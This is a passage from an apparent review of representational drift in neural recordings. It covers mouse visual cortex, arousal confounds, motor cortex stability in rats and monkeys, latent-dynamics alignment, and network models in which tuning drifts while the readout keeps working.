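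The example also explains an apparent contradiction between the two studies. Marks and Goard found that correlations between neurons changed over weeks, while Deitch and colleagues found that correlations between moments were stable. In the table, the correlation between neurons 1 and 2 changes from 0 on day 1 to −0.87 later, although the relations between moments stay the same. Deitch and colleagues also found that correlations between the tuning of different neurons drifted in their own data.

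In "pseudo-mice", which combine neurons from many animals, matrices from different sessions stayed about as similar as matrices from the same session, while the population vectors grew less alike. Including more neurons made the matrices more stable.

This stability may not require a mechanism that protects the relations between patterns. The entries of the matrix depend on totals over the whole population. If neurons drift independently but the mix of response types stays the same, those totals hardly change, just as two large polls give similar results with no respondents in common. Combining neurons from different animals makes independent drift more likely, because neurons in different brains cannot drift together.

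The study's comparison between animals supports this reading. A classifier could identify which visual area the neurons came from using only the similarity matrix, even when it had been trained on a separate group of mice. The two groups shared no neurons, so weights on individual neurons could not have been carried over from one group to the other.

If the matrix of relations between patterns is preserved, a downstream area that can relearn only needs to find the new position of the whole set, and a few known examples may be enough for that. Researchers use the same principle to align recordings of movement from different days. But Deitch and colleagues expect the relations to survive to some degree both when drift stays in the null space and when downstream connections compensate for it, so finding them preserved does not favour either account.

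### Arousal and running

An alert mouse has wider pupils and tends to run more, and both alertness and running affect neurons throughout the brain. In *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, Sadra Sadeh and Claudia Clopath (2022) used the Neuropixels recordings from the same collection to argue that changes in behaviour can be mistaken for drift. They compared two blocks of showings of the same film clip, more than an hour apart. For every pair of showings, they correlated V1 population activity and plotted the result against the difference in pupil size. Activity was less similar when pupil size differed more.

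Since time had also passed between the blocks, the researchers compared mice with one another to test whether time alone could explain the loss of similarity in activity. Activity stayed fairly stable in mice whose pupils had changed little, and the largest losses occurred in mice with the largest changes in pupil size. Time alone should have produced about the same loss in every mouse, because the delay was similar for all of them. The relation between pupil change and lost similarity was weaker in the mice that watched longer blocks, possibly because their behaviour also changed within each block.

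Arousal might have acted like a volume control that multiplies a neuron's response to the film. In that case, the neurons with the most reliable film responses should also have been the most sensitive to arousal, but the two properties were unrelated. The recordings fitted a model in which the influences add up:

r = S + βT + N,

where S is a neuron's response to the film, β is the level of arousal, T is the neuron's sensitivity to arousal and N is noise. A neuron with S = 5 and T = 2 has an activity of 7 when β = 1 and 11 when β = 3, ignoring noise. A neuron with S = 5 and T = 0 stays at 5. The population pattern has changed although no neuron's response to the film has.

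Hippocampal area CA1 provided a good check because its neurons had almost no reliable response to the clip. Their activity also became less similar between the two blocks, but that change cannot have been drift in how CA1 represented the clip.

Sadeh and Clopath also tested a frozen readout by training a linear decoder on the first block to identify one-second pieces of the clip, then applying it to the second block. The decoder could barely tell the pieces apart when it used all the neurons, but it did better with only those that responded most reliably to the film. However, Sadeh and Clopath apparently calculated reliability partly from the second block, so the selection relied on hindsight, as in the hippocampal decoding tests. The decoder also did better in the group with 30 showings per block than in the group with ten. A longer training period includes more variation in arousal, so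 the resulting readout may be less sensitive to it.

Changes in behaviour complicate the comparison of gratings with film. In the Allen recordings, pupil size and running increased significantly between the two blocks of film but not between the two blocks of gratings. Film responses might therefore look less stable partly because behaviour varies more during films. Marks and Goard tracked the pupils of four mice over several weeks. They found no significant difference in how pupil size changed between the two stimuli, and no clear link with drift in individual animals. Sadeh and Clopath interpret the same data differently and see more drift where pupils shrank more. Four mice are too few to decide between these interpretations. In Marks and Goard's main experiment, the gratings also always came before the film, so the mice may have been in a different state by the time they saw the film.

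Sadeh and Clopath conclude that behaviour accounts for "a significant fraction" of the change but give no overall percentage. Their case is strongest for changes in firing rate within a day. Two blocks cannot show whether a change is cumulative, and they do not rule out slow learning or plasticity over days and weeks.

Deitch and colleagues found that running speed and pupil size were similar across the three days of imaging, but similar overall distributions can hide opposite changes in individual mice. Bauer and colleagues provide better evidence that some drift remains after accounting for behaviour. They found that preferred orientation differed too little between running and resting trials in a session to explain the shifts over several days. When they discarded the half of the shifts that changes in behaviour could have affected most, the rate of drift stayed about the same. Measured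 behaviour therefore seems to explain much of the change in firing rates over an hour, but little of the slow change in orientation tuning over weeks. Posture, whisker movements and other unrecorded behaviour could still contribute.

### Brain scans of people

In *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, Roth and Merriam (2023) looked for drift in human V1 using the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of functional MRI scans from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs in 30 to 40 sessions over many months. Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They fitted a model that predicts the response of each small volume of tissue, or voxel, from the content of a photograph, and tested how well it predicted responses in other sessions. The fits changed cumulatively over the months, mainly because the strength of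 the voxels' responses changed. The differences between the population's responses to different images remained the same.

This resembles the mouse results, in which firing rates changed more than tuning and the relations between patterns were stable. But a voxel contains many thousands of neurons. If half of them stopped responding to an image and others replaced them, the voxel's response could stay the same, so the scans cannot detect the kind of turnover seen in the mouse recordings. The signal can also change while the neurons are stable, because blood flow, attention and alertness affect it. The volunteers had to judge whether they had seen each photograph before, a task that changes as the number of photographs to remember grows. The study therefore shows that a model fitted to human V1 can become less accurate over time, but not that individual human neurons drift.

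### Four cortical regions over 47 days

In the figure-8 maze, Peters and colleagues recorded more than 110,000 neurons across the visual, retrosplenial, somatosensory and motor cortex. The retrosplenial cortex helps combine landmarks with an animal's sense of where it is. They posted the work on the preprint server Research Square in June 2026, before peer review.

The similarity of activity between sessions decayed at nearly the same rate in all four regions, with a time constant of 9.1 sessions in the visual cortex and between 9.3 and 9.9 in the others. Behaviour probably does not explain most of this drift, because the mice's movements and the forces they applied changed much more at some places in the maze than at others, while neural activity drifted at a similar rate throughout the maze.

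The team then tested whether the drift amounted to a rotation of the population code. For each session they made a table X with 36 rows, one for each position in the maze, and one column for each neuron. To align two sessions, they looked for the rotation or reflection Q that made

|X₂ − X₁Q|²

as small as possible. After the best rotation, the remaining difference was about a quarter of the length of the later activity, or roughly 7% of its squared length. When they shuffled the positions in one session before fitting, the remaining difference was as large as the activity itself.

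However, the fit is very flexible. A rotation of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 adjustable parameters, while 36 positions provide only 36,000 numbers to match. Even with shuffled positions, the best rotation brought the correlation between sessions to about 0.50, compared with 0.98 for the real data. Peters and colleagues describe fitting and scoring the rotation on the same average patterns. Fitting it on positions in one loop of the maze and testing it on the other would be more convincing.

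Shuffled data are also a weak baseline for the similarity matrices. Neighbouring positions in a maze produce similar activity in almost any population with spatial tuning, and the team's smoothing of the recordings increased this similarity. Shuffling destroys it, so the real matrices would have matched each other better than shuffled ones even if much of the finer structure had changed. The correlation between real matrices fell slightly with time, from 0.973 for neighbouring sessions to 0.939 for the most distant ones.

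The preprint's other main claim is that the regions drift together. Regions could drift independently and still have similar time constants, so Peters and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to each region's loss of similarity and calculated how far each pair of sessions fell above or below it. When the visual cortex had changed more than its curve predicted, the other regions usually had too. The average correlation between regions in these deviations was 0.66, and it was positive in all 33 comparisons. After the team removed the effect of measured behaviour and left out the first three sessions, when the mice were getting used to the maze, the average fell to 0.49 but the correlation remained positive in every comparison.

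A poor recording could produce the same result. If the image was dim in one session, activity in all four regions would look less similar to activity in every other session. The team acknowledges that its test cannot rule out shared recording quality or a shared brain state as the cause. Its statistical test also shuffled pairs of sessions as though they were independent, although one bad session affects up to 13 pairs.

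Even if the coordination is real, it concerns only how much each region changed. Drift in two regions could speed up and slow down together while their activity moved in unrelated directions, and a fixed set of connections between them would then fail just as it would if they drifted independently. To test whether fixed connections would keep working, researchers would have to fit a readout that predicts one region's activity from another's in an early session and apply it unchanged in later ones.

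## Motor cortex and learned movements

Motor areas offer a stricter test of drift because their output drives movements that researchers can measure. The primary motor cortex (M1) is the main cortical source of signals to the spinal cord, and the premotor cortex in front of it helps plan movements. Many neurons in both areas fire most when the arm reaches in one direction, called the neuron's preferred direction. If preferred directions change while the reaches stay the same, motor cortex drifts too.

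### Many circuits for one movement

Rokni, Richardson and colleagues (2007) reported in *Motor learning with unstable neural representations* that the tuning of monkeys' motor cortex neurons drifted slowly and at random while the monkeys made familiar reaches. When the monkeys learned a new version of the task, the tuning also shifted systematically.

Rokni and colleagues propose that neural activity can drift while movements stay the same because motor cortex is redundant, meaning that many combinations of synaptic strengths produce the same movement. For example, suppose an input of strength x drives two neurons through connections u1 and u2, and both neurons pull equally on one muscle. The muscle then receives (u1 + u2)x. Connections of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all produce the same movement, but the activity of neuron 1 is 2x, x or 0. Rokni and colleagues suggest that learning changes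 synapses partly at random. Practice would correct errors in the sum u1 + u2, but the difference between the two connections could keep changing because it doesn't affect the movement.

Other groups found less change in similar reaching experiments. According to the review *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, one difficulty is that measurement noise strongly affects tuning curves. Researchers usually fit a neuron's firing rate f to the reach direction θ with

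f = b + a cos(θ − θ*),

where b is the average rate, a is the depth of tuning and θ* is the preferred direction. Suppose a is 10 spikes per second, the rate varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10, and the animal makes 80 reaches a day, spread evenly over all directions. The estimate of θ* then has a standard error of about 9°. Between two days the preferred direction would typically appear to shift by about 13°, even if the neuron had not changed at all.

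Long recordings can separate such noise from drift, but the early studies with conflicting results on single neurons compared recordings made only one to four days apart.

### Following neurons around the clock

In *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues (2022) trained six rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. The rats could move however they liked between presses, so each developed its own sequence of paw movements and repeated it for weeks. An automated system trained them in their home cages, which kept conditions constant from day to day.

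The team implanted electrodes in the motor cortex of three rats and in the dorsolateral striatum of the other three. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, and rats need its dorsolateral part to perform the skill. The electrodes recorded continuously for weeks, using a method introduced in *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* (Dhawale, Poddar and colleagues, 2017). Continuous recording makes neurons easier to follow because software can track gradual changes in a neuron's spike shape instead of matching cells between separate sessions.

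Recordings lasted 63 days in one of the motor cortex rats and 43 days in one of the striatum rats, but most neurons stayed within range of the electrodes for much less time. The analysis of neurons followed for at least two weeks included only 24 from motor cortex and 25 from the striatum.

For each neuron and day, Jensen and colleagues averaged the firing rate at every moment of the movement over all trials. They then correlated these activity profiles between days. In the neurons they followed for two weeks or more, the correlation stayed high throughout, whereas profiles from different neurons had a correlation near zero. To measure the rate of change, they fitted

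ρ = βe^(−t/τ)

to each neuron they had followed for at least four days. Here ρ is the correlation between two days, t is the number of days between them, β is the similarity at short intervals and τ is the time constant. A larger τ means slower change. The percentages in the table follow from the time constants.

| Area | Median τ | Loss of similarity in two weeks | τ extrapolated to long recordings | Loss of similarity in two weeks |
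|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | 29 days | 38% | 75 days | 17% |
| Dorsolateral striatum | 87 days | 15% | 103 days | 13% |

The median for motor cortex is hard to call stable, since Peters and colleagues found a time constant of roughly a month across four regions of mouse cortex and called the change drift. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one describes the activity profiles of single neurons and the other describes the pattern across a population. Still, the case for stability in motor cortex depends on the extrapolated value and on what caused the remaining change.

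Extrapolating from short recordings can exaggerate drift. Hormones, motivation and other internal states fluctuate over hours or days but stay within limits. Suppose such fluctuations lower the correlation from 0.9 to 0.8 within three days, and it then stays there. An exponential curve fitted to those three days has a time constant of about 25 days and predicts a correlation below 0.3 after a month.

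Neurons with longer recordings did appear more stable, but stable neurons might also have been easier to follow. The team therefore repeated the analysis on neurons with at least two weeks of data, using only part of each recording. The same neurons appeared less stable when the team used fewer days. This is good evidence that short recordings led the team to overestimate drift, but the estimates of 75 and 103 days are still extrapolations well beyond the longest time the team followed any single neuron.

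### Changes in movement

The rats' movements also changed slightly over the weeks, although the animals kept earning rewards. The team filmed the forelimbs at 120 frames per second and found that their average velocities were less similar the further apart the days were. Even a neuron with a fixed relation to movement would therefore have changed its activity.

Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of consecutive days to test whether each neuron's activity changed more when the movement changed more. The average correlation between the two kinds of change was 0.25 in motor cortex and 0.30 in the striatum. When they shuffled the days in the movement data, the correlations were much smaller.

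Measurements of small changes contain a lot of noise, so these correlations can be weak even when the relation between activity and movement is fixed. To calculate how strong they would be in that case, the team fitted a model that predicted each neuron's spikes from forelimb movement on one day, then used it to simulate spikes from the recorded movements on later days. In this simulation, changes in movement caused all the systematic change in activity, yet the correlations were only 0.22 for motor cortex and 0.38 for the striatum. The real neurons therefore behaved much as neurons with a fixed relation to movement would.

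This supports a stable code in single neurons more directly than a high correlation between days does. Drift in the null space should have had little connection with the movement. The results instead suggest that much of the change reached the output and altered the movement in ways that didn't affect the reward. Whether this counts as representational drift depends on the output one chooses. It does if the output is task performance, because the rats earned their rewards as before, but the relation between neurons and movement may not have drifted at all.

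Similar correlations do not prove that movement explains all of the change, and comparisons of consecutive days provide little evidence about a separate, slower drift over weeks. The team sensibly held behaviour constant by analysing only trials in each rat's most common style of movement, which made up 37% to 93% of trials depending on the rat, but the results may not apply to less stereotyped movements.

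The team also tested a frozen readout that predicted forelimb movement from 16 neurons recorded together, and its performance did not deteriorate. This is what one would expect from a stable code, although the test used few neurons and covered only a week.

Rats need motor cortex to learn the lever-pressing skill but not to perform it, so the recordings from motor cortex do not show that its stability keeps the skill intact. Its neurons may have been stable because they received steady signals from other areas and from the moving body. Activity was also stable when the rats shook themselves dry, with median time constants of 75 days in motor cortex and 102 days in the striatum. The same explanation fits this result, because circuits outside both areas generate this innate movement. The striatal recordings during lever pressing are better evidence about how the brain maintains a skill, because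 the rats could not perform the skill without the striatum.

### Other recordings of the same neurons

*Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* (2026) tracked M1 neurons in mice for more than a month after the animals had mastered a reaching and grasping task. The neurons' activity was highly consistent, especially in weeks 7 to 13 of training. However, this consistency was compared statistically with that of time-shifted trials, and a slowly drifting neuron can easily exceed that baseline.

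By contrast, *Emergence of Task-Related Motor Cortical Dysfunction in Mice with Progressive Parkinsonism* (2026) reports considerable change even in its healthy control mice. The researchers sorted motor cortex neurons by whether their activity rose or fell during movement. Only 4% of the neurons whose activity rose, and 10% of those whose activity fell, stayed in the same category at three or more ages between 14 and 20 weeks. Categories exaggerate change, because a small shift can move a neuron across the boundary. But agreement across ages was also low on a standard measure that corrects for chance (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement).

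Brain–computer interfaces provide another test because they convert neural activity directly into the movement of a cursor or a robot, so the experimenters know which neurons the readout uses. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (Ganguly and Carmena, 2009) describes a 19-day experiment in which performance became stable after day 8. From then on, 14 of the 15 units showed no significant change in preferred direction. An earlier interface experiment that Jensen and colleagues cite found variable neurons instead. Jensen and colleagues also warn that an interface bypasses the brain's natural readout, which may affect how stable the neurons are.

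### Extracting the shared signals

Recordings of the same neurons rarely last long enough to study a skill over years. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, avoided this problem by looking for signals that many neurons share. They trained six monkeys to move a handle from a central position to one of several targets, usually eight, arranged in a circle. The recordings spanned about 20 to 750 days, depending on the animal. Hand velocities on different days had average correlations above 0.77, so the reaches were fairly consistent.

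Each monkey had one or more grids of 96 electrodes in M1, in the premotor cortex, or in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin and muscles. The team counted all the spikes at each electrode, even when they came from several neurons, in bins of 30 milliseconds, and smoothed the counts. This gave a table X for each day, with one row per electrode and one column per time bin.

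The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the direction in activity space along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The team kept the first ten directions for M1, 15 for the premotor cortex and eight for the somatosensory cortex. If the rows of P are these directions, then

L = PX (after subtracting each electrode's average)

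is a smaller table with one row per direction. Its rows are called latent dynamics, and they describe how the population's main shared patterns rise and fall during a reach.

Latent dynamics from two days can't be compared directly, even if the underlying signals are the same. Suppose a population carries two uncorrelated signals of equal strength, z1 and z2. On day A, the two rows of L might contain z1 and z2. On day B, the electrodes pick up a different mixture of neurons, and the rows contain z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. The first rows from the two days then have a correlation of only 0.71, but half the sum of day B's rows is z1, and half their difference is z2.

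### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis finds such combinations automatically. It needs columns that correspond, so Gallego and colleagues used the same number of reaches to each target on both days and put them in the same order. Each column of LA then describes the same moment of the same kind of reach as the matching column of LB. The analysis chooses weights a and b to maximise

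corr(aᵀLA, bᵀLB).

This is the first canonical correlation. The analysis then finds more pairs of weights in the same way, each giving signals uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has used all ten dimensions.

In practice, the calculation has three steps:

1. Rewrite each day's latent dynamics in terms of uncorrelated signals of equal size, using the factorisations LAᵀ = QARA and LBᵀ = QBRB. The columns of QA and QB contain the new signals.
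2. Compare the two sets of signals by factorising QAᵀQB = USVᵀ. The numbers on the diagonal of S are the canonical correlations.
3. Compute the maps MA = RA⁻¹U and MB = RB⁻¹V, which take each day's latent dynamics into the shared coordinates. The product LBᵀMBMA⁻¹ then expresses day B's activity in the coordinates of day A.

After the third step, researchers can apply a decoder fitted on day A to day B without changing its weights. This is neither a purely frozen readout nor a refitted one, because the decoder stays fixed but the alignment uses data from day B, including the target of each reach. (Aligning a language model's activations before and after an update needs no such labels, because researchers can give both versions the same text.)

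Alignment can stretch and skew the activity as well as rotate it, so high canonical correlations show that two days contain the same signals, but not that the representational geometry stayed the same. The alignment maps are much less flexible than the rotations Peters and colleagues fitted to the mouse cortex. A map between two ten-dimensional spaces has 100 adjustable numbers, while each reach provides 18 time points in each dimension.

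### Frozen, aligned and refitted decoders

In one monkey's M1, Gallego and colleagues averaged the four highest canonical correlations across days and divided that by the same average for two halves of one day's trials. The ratio was 0.93, so the shared signals were almost as similar across days as within one. Without alignment, the ratio was 0.38. Because the average left out the other six dimensions, weaker signals may have changed more.

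The team then decoded hand velocity from M1. A decoder with fixed weights got much worse across days when it used the electrode signals directly. After alignment, a fixed decoder predicted velocity nearly as well as one refitted on the same day, even in recordings up to two years apart. Results were similar in the somatosensory cortex over about 45 days.

The team used premotor cortex activity from before the movement to predict which of eight targets a monkey would choose.

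| Readout | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Fitted and tested on the same day | 73% |
| Fitted on another day, with alignment | 54% |
| Fitted on another day, without alignment | 23% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

Alignment recovered most, but not all, of the lost accuracy in this example. Gallego and colleagues report that aligned classifiers did nearly as well as same-day classifiers on average.

One objection is that similar movements alone could produce high canonical correlations, because the analysis would find shared signals if neurons on both days simply followed the hand. To test this, the team simulated neurons that responded only to the direction and speed of movement, using tuning fitted to each day's recordings. The simulated populations aligned less well than the real ones, so this simple tuning cannot explain the whole result. A simulation that included muscle forces or sensory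 feedback might have aligned better. The premotor results are better evidence against the objection, because premotor signals were similar across days before the hand moved.

### Different neurons on different days

The frozen decoders could have failed even if individual neurons did not drift, because an electrode that shifts slightly in the brain can lose one neuron and pick up another. *Chronic stability of single-channel neurophysiological correlates of gross and fine reaching movements* (2019) reports that in earlier recordings from humans and other primates, fewer than 40% of single units were stable over 15 days. Gallego and colleagues attribute much of the change at their electrodes to this turnover. Neurons downstream of motor cortex do not lose their inputs when an electrode moves, so the brain's own readout could have kept working without adjustment.

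Jensen and colleagues simulated networks of 250 units that produced five output signals. In one version the connections stayed almost the same, while in another they changed gradually until the single units behaved quite differently. Both versions produced the same outputs, and their latent dynamics showed the same high similarity over time after alignment. Two years of stable latent dynamics are therefore compatible with either stable or drifting neurons.

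### Birdsong as a test case

An adult zebra finch sings one song in almost the same way throughout its life. If stereotyped behaviour is enough to keep single neurons stable, the premotor neurons that control the song should be among the most stable in any animal.

Jensen and colleagues cite two studies that disagree about whether neural activity during song is stable over time. Katlowitz, Picardo and Long (2018) found that it stayed stable for months, but *Unstable neurons underlie a stable learned behavior* (Liberti and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite. Both groups used calcium imaging, so a difference between imaging and electrodes does not explain the disagreement. The groups may have matched cells or measured similarity differently, or recorded different neurons.

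Even if the finding of stability is correct, stereotyped behaviour may not be the cause. The finch has a circuit dedicated to its song, and that circuit is plastic mainly during a critical period early in life. Its neurons might be stable because the adult bird learns nothing else with them. Rats use the same motor areas for many learned and innate movements, so the stability of their neurons is harder to explain this way. If the finding of instability is correct, a highly repeatable movement does not guarantee stable neurons.

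### Whether motor areas are an exception

Motor areas may be stable because they are close to the muscles, where a change in activity soon changes movement. Areas further from the muscles might be able to drift because later circuits can compensate, and the drift might even help them learn quickly. Jensen and colleagues consider this possibility but also suggest that less constrained behaviour could explain some of the drift reported in parietal cortex.

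Better control of behaviour would probably reduce the drift measured in other areas, as the effects of pupil size and running in visual cortex suggest, but it is unlikely to eliminate it. Correcting statistically for measured behaviour barely slowed the drift that Peters and colleagues found, and hippocampal maps drifted even in tightly controlled virtual mazes. These corrections could not account for unmeasured movements, but those movements would have to explain most of the drift in several areas at once for better control to eliminate it.

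Motor areas are not consistently an exception to drift. Motor cortex was one of the four regions recorded in the figure-8 maze, and it drifted about as fast as visual cortex. That analysis compared activity at the same position in the maze, whereas the rat recordings compared activity at the same moment of a well-practised movement. A neuron that consistently tracks movement can appear to drift when researchers plot its activity against position. Marks and Goard compared responses to gratings and film and reached the related conclusion that stability depends on the information a neuron encodes as well as the area it belongs to.

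The rat recordings therefore suggest that single neurons can keep a nearly fixed relation to a learned movement for weeks, even in circuits that continue to learn. They do not show that parietal or hippocampal neurons would do the same if the animals moved more consistently. Testing that would require continuous recordings from parietal and motor neurons in the same animals during a stereotyped skill that depends on both areas. If the parietal neurons still changed faster than the motor neurons after researchers had accounted for movement, the difference would come from the brain areas rather than the behaviour.

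## Simulated circuits that drift and keep working

Recordings show that brain activity drifts, but they rarely include the synapses that changed or the neurons that read out the activity. In a simulation, a researcher can inspect every connection, choose what causes the drift and check whether the circuit's own readout still works. A simulation can therefore show that an explanation is possible, but not that the brain works that way.

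### Different networks with the same output

One of the simplest networks that can drift without making errors has two layers and computes

y = W2W1x.

The matrix W1 turns the input x into the activity of a hidden layer, h = W1x, and W2 is the readout that turns h into the output y. Take any matrix G that has an inverse, and replace W1 by GW1 and W2 by W2G⁻¹. The hidden activity changes from h to Gh, but the output stays the same, because

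(W2G⁻¹)(GW1)x = W2W1x.

For example, a network with two hidden neurons could receive the inputs A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). In the table, a negative value means activity below the neuron's baseline. The rotation uses a G with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the stretch uses a G with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

| Network | Hidden activity for A | Hidden activity for B | Its own readout | Its outputs for A and B | Outputs with the original readout |
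|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Rotated | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
| Stretched | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, −3) | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |

All three networks compute the same function, but the original network's readout fails on the other two. The rotation keeps the patterns for A and B at right angles, while the stretch brings them to within 18° of each other, so a stable function does not guarantee a stable representational geometry.

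Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the complete set of weights that solve a given task in a two-layer linear network. They found that the network can solve the task with almost any geometry in its hidden layer. They also trained a nonlinear network to classify handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

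Noise in the weights removes much of this freedom. If independent noise of a suitable size disturbs every weight, the expected error grows with

|W1X|² + |W2|²,

where X contains all the inputs and each term is a sum of squared entries. This cost is 4 for the original network, 4 for the rotated one and 20 for the stretched one. Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the lowest cost all have the same geometry and differ only by rotations and reflections. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect.

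Since real synapses are noisy, this could help explain why the relations between patterns lasted in visual cortex, although the relations between odours did change in piriform cortex. The proof does not depend on any learning rule, so it does not show that a brain would find these solutions.

### How noisy learning wanders

Learning can supply the change a network needs to move from one solution to another. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) studied a network that keeps learning after it has mastered its task. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights after each example or small batch to reduce the error on it. The adjustments fluctuate because the examples differ.

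They separated these fluctuations into two parts. Learning reverses movement away from the set of solutions because it raises the error, but movement along the set leaves the error unchanged, so it accumulates uncorrected as a random walk.

Suppose every step adds a random change of about 0.01 in each direction, and learning removes a tenth of any deviation from the set of solutions. The deviation settles at a typical size of about 0.023, however long the network runs. Movement along the set, which learning does not correct, grows to a typical size of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 after 10,000 steps. Continued learning can produce both bounded noise and the cumulative change that defines drift.

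Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that the hidden activity for a stimulus drifts more slowly if the network receives that stimulus more often. This agrees with the slower drift of responses to familiar odours in piriform cortex.

Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar explanation in *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models during noisy representation learning*. Their networks use Hebbian learning without a teacher, while inhibition between neurons keeps them from all learning the same response. The aim is to give similar inputs similar activity patterns, which amounts to minimising the sum of

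(xa·xb − ya·yb)²

over all pairs of inputs a and b, where y is the network's activity. Rotating all the activity patterns together leaves every product ya·yb unchanged, so all the rotated versions are equally good. Noise in the synapses makes the network wander among them. Single neurons change their tuning, but they do so in a coordinated way that preserves the similarities between patterns.

Braun and colleagues tested how such drift affects a fixed readout in a linear network with 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. For the least constrained solutions they tested, they repeatedly added random noise to the weights and then used gradient descent to restore the correct outputs, for 100 steps in total. They fitted a linear decoder to the hidden activity at the start and applied it unchanged after every step. Its error rose rapidly, although the network still solved the task.

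The network's own readout succeeded because gradient descent kept adjusting W2 using the correct answers, which a brain often lacks. The speed of the failure also cannot be converted into days, because the researchers chose the size of each random step.

### Drift without changes in synapses

In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Caroline Haimerl and Christian Machens attribute much of the drift in recordings to changes in excitability, meaning how easily a neuron fires. If a neuron only responds to its inputs, a change in excitability makes its responses stronger or weaker but doesn't change its preferred stimulus. Haimerl and Machens show that when neurons inhibit one another, a change in excitability can also change the preferred stimulus.

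Their network represents an input x by an estimate y, which a fixed readout computes from the spikes. Neuron n has a coding direction Dn and fires when

Dn·(x − y) > Tn.

The left side is the error of the estimate along the neuron's coding direction, and Tn is the neuron's threshold. Each spike moves y along Dn and reduces the error, which also makes neurons with similar coding directions less likely to fire. A neuron with a higher threshold needs a larger error to fire, so neurons with similar coding directions fire first and correct the error.

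An idealised network of six neurons, with coding directions at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, shows how this changes tuning. Normally, the neuron at 60° alone represents an input at 60°. If it stops firing, the neurons at 0° and 120° can replace it by firing equally, because two arrows of length 1 at 0° and 120° add up to an arrow of length 1 at 60°. For an input of length 1 at an angle θ between 0° and 120°, the neuron at 0° must now fire at a rate of

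sin(120° − θ)/sin 120°.

This is largest at θ = 30°, so its preferred direction has shifted by 30° towards the silent neuron. But its coding direction is still 0°, and the original readout still gives the right answer.

Haimerl and Machens then simulated 2,592 neurons that encoded small images, and varied the thresholds at random from day to day. Neurons dropped in and out at rates similar to those in the parietal recordings, and preferred orientations shifted about as much as in mouse visual cortex. The network's fixed readout reconstructed the images equally well throughout.

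Decoders that Haimerl and Machens fitted did worse. These were trained to distinguish pairs of gratings from 5% of the active neurons, as if recording from part of a brain area. A decoder trained on the first day lost accuracy over the following days, but one trained on many days recovered much of the lost accuracy. Because the first decoder had only one day's data, it relied on each neuron's preference at that time, which can differ from the neuron's coding direction.

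If excitability fluctuates around a fixed average, however, the activity will eventually stop moving away from its starting point. Under the cumulative criterion, that would be slow noise rather than drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues list such fluctuations as one cause of noise that reverts to its average, although they accept that longer-lasting changes can cause drift.

Excitability can also cause drift by changing synapses. In the simulation in *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* (Delamare, Zaki and colleagues, 2024), reactivating a memory also activated other neurons that happened to be highly excitable at the time. Hebbian learning then connected them to the memory's original neurons, so the group that stored the memory gradually changed. An output neuron with plastic synapses could still recover the memory. New neurons may also cause drift.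 In the simulated olfactory bulb of *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*, adding them changed the responses of single mitral and tufted cells but preserved the representation of odours.

### Telling the sources apart

Drift in excitability and drift in synapses should differ most in how far tuning can eventually move. In the excitability model, a neuron's fixed coding direction limits the shift in its preferred orientation, so the distribution of shifts should eventually have a single peak at zero and few values near the maximum of 90°. When Haimerl and Machens added noise to the synapses of a small network, preferred directions could eventually shift by any amount. If neurons drift as slowly as they did in visual cortex, month-long recordings cannot distinguish these outcomes, because slow synaptic drift would also produce small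 shifts at first.

Comparing several environments is more informative, because a change in excitability affects the whole cell and should appear in every environment, whereas a change in a few synapses may affect only one. Geva and colleagues' hippocampal recordings suggest that both sources contribute, since activity changed together in two environments but tuning changed separately in each. However, changes in neighbouring cells' excitability might also affect tuning differently in each environment.

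The most direct experiment would block synaptic plasticity in the drifting area, since any drift caused by changes in excitability should continue. Blocking only Hebbian learning would not be enough. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, review evidence that synapses also change at random, even when the neurons are inactive.

### Following a drifting code without a teacher

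If synapses do drift, downstream neurons may have to adjust. The learning rule that tracked the parietal code changed its weights by only about 10% per day, but it used the mouse's true position to correct its errors. In *Self-healing codes* (2022), Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary simulated readout neurons that had no external error signal. They found that Hebbian learning and homeostatic control of firing can together compensate for gradual drift if the population code is redundant. Feedback among the readout neurons could then correct further errors.

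A calculation much simpler than their simulations shows what each ingredient adds. Suppose input A activates ten neurons, each with an activity of 1, and a readout neuron has a weight of 0.1 from each of them, so its response to A is 1. Every day, the neuron that has responded to A for longest stops responding and a new one replaces it. With fixed weights, the readout neuron's response falls by 0.1 per day and reaches zero after ten days.

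A simple Hebbian rule with decay is

Δwi = η(y·ri/10 − wi),

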